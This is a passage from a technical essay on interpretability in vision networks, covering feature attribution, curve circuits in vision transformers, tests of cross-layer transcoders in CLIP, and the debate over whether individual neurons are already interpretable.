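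Their method works backwards from the feature's activation to estimate how much each patch of the input contributed to it. To test the estimates, the researchers added patches to a blank image in order of estimated importance and measured how quickly the activation returned. It returned faster than when they added the patches where the feature was most active. A "roaring face" feature required eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth.

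Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Misplaced features were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, at about 14%. The judgements are subjective, and a mostly blank image is an unusual input. Still, adding patches tests the estimate by running the model, a test that a heat map alone does not provide.

The same caution applies to deep convolutional layers, even though these spread information through kernels and pooling windows instead of attention. Their receptive fields can cover the whole photograph, so the evidence for a feature may lie far from the brightest cell. A mistake of this kind would also affect the study of circuits, because someone who labelled the despair feature "floor" would look for floor features among its inputs.

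### Curves in vision transformers

Vision transformers are a useful comparison because they don't use repeated pooling. A common type cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 16-by-16-pixel patches and keeps the resulting 14-by-14 grid through all its layers. If shrinking feature maps were the main obstacle to tracing features, these networks should be much easier to study.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes learned features at every layer of three vision transformers, with about 6,600 labelled by hand. One circuit follows much the same steps as the curve circuit in InceptionV1. Colour-contrast features in the first layer combine into a line feature, line features combine into a curve feature, and line and curve features together form a detector for the upper half of a round shape. So networks that combine positions in very different ways can still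 build curves from lines.

The fixed grid also causes a loss of position, though. One first-layer feature detects an L-shaped corner that sits within a single patch but misses the same corner when it falls across several patches. A small shift can therefore matter here, as it does with a pooling grid.

The circuits also leave out position. To keep them small enough to read, the researchers averaged each feature's activations over all patches, much like global average pooling. The curve circuit therefore shows that lines contribute to curves, but not where the lines have to be. Its connections are gradient-based estimates, which omit the details of attention.

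The study directly compared circuits of neurons with circuits of learned features by measuring how much of the model's score for a category each preserved, averaged over circuits of different sizes. In the standard classifier, circuits of learned features preserved 94%, compared with 61% for circuits of neurons. The gap was larger in the other two models. This is evidence for using learned features, but only in these transformers and with this way of finding circuits.

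Another approach replaces parts of the network instead of just describing their output. A transcoder uses sparse features to predict a layer's output from its input. A cross-layer transcoder also uses features from all earlier layers, so it represents influence across layers directly. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tested cross-layer transcoders in CLIP models by replacing the MLP blocks, which process each patch separately, and leaving attention unchanged. The table shows one model's accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories. The summary token is an extra vector that collects information for the final answer.

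| What the transcoders replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.4% |
| All 12 layers, summary token only | 80.9% |
| Last 2 layers, all tokens | 80.6% |
| Last 5 layers, all tokens | 80.4% |
| Last 9 layers, all tokens | 75.4% |
| All 12 layers, all tokens | 68.9% |

Each transcoder reconstructed its layer well when tested alone, capturing about 90% of the variance on average. But errors accumulated when one imperfect reconstruction fed the next layer, particularly in the patches, which carry the spatial information. Good reconstruction of a single layer therefore does not show that learned features capture the computation across many layers. The same test would be worth running on a convolutional network with its pooling layers in place.

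### The case for neurons

Some researchers now think the move away from neurons was a mistake. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that most neurons have one main function and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing units in InceptionV1. Cammarata also co-wrote *Zoom In*, which introduced the best-known examples of these units, and *Structuring Sparsity*.

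For convolutional networks, the main evidence comes from retrained versions of InceptionV1. Almost none of the units in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata judged 99 to 100% of last-layer units easy to interpret in a version with the same size and training data, but with changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly understandable. Smaller ones had units for broader categories, such as one unit for many kinds of car, instead of units that mixed unrelated things.

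Cammarata also disputes the car example, in which InceptionV1 seemed to store a car feature in units for dogs. If the car were stored in superposition, later units should recover it from that combination of dog units, but Cammarata found that none do. Others could check this with the weight formula for learned features, by using the supposed car pattern as *d*ᵢ and looking for later units with a large weight from it.

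If architecture causes the mixing, researchers who want to trace features could start with a network whose units are easier to understand. But retraining the original architecture still produces messy deep layers, so anyone explaining the original InceptionV1 still has to deal with them. Judging a unit "easily interpretable" is also weak evidence that its connections explain its response.

The essay's best-known figure is that about 90% of neurons have one main job. This is a preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B, and it counts positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata reports similar results for larger language models, such as Kimi K3, and stresses that the number depends on the threshold for a single job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical evidence, which also concerns language models.

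Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, reach a related conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds the name John both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the unrelated question of who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They didn't study convolutional networks, where the equivalent step would be to compare a unit's outgoing weights with what excites it.

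In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) replied to the language-model results by testing how many neurons 23 open models need at once, keeping only the most active ones for each token (a word or piece of a word). Larger models needed more neurons to keep their predictions almost unchanged, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. A circuit can therefore be too large to follow even if each of its neurons is understandable.

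The dispute over InceptionV1 would benefit from a comparison like those already made in vision transformers. Researchers could build circuits from units, single learned directions and blocks in both the original and the retrained network, then measure how many components each circuit needs to reproduce a later unit's response on new photographs. Including photographs with the same parts in different arrangements would show whether a smaller circuit still depends on how the parts are arranged or only on which parts are present.
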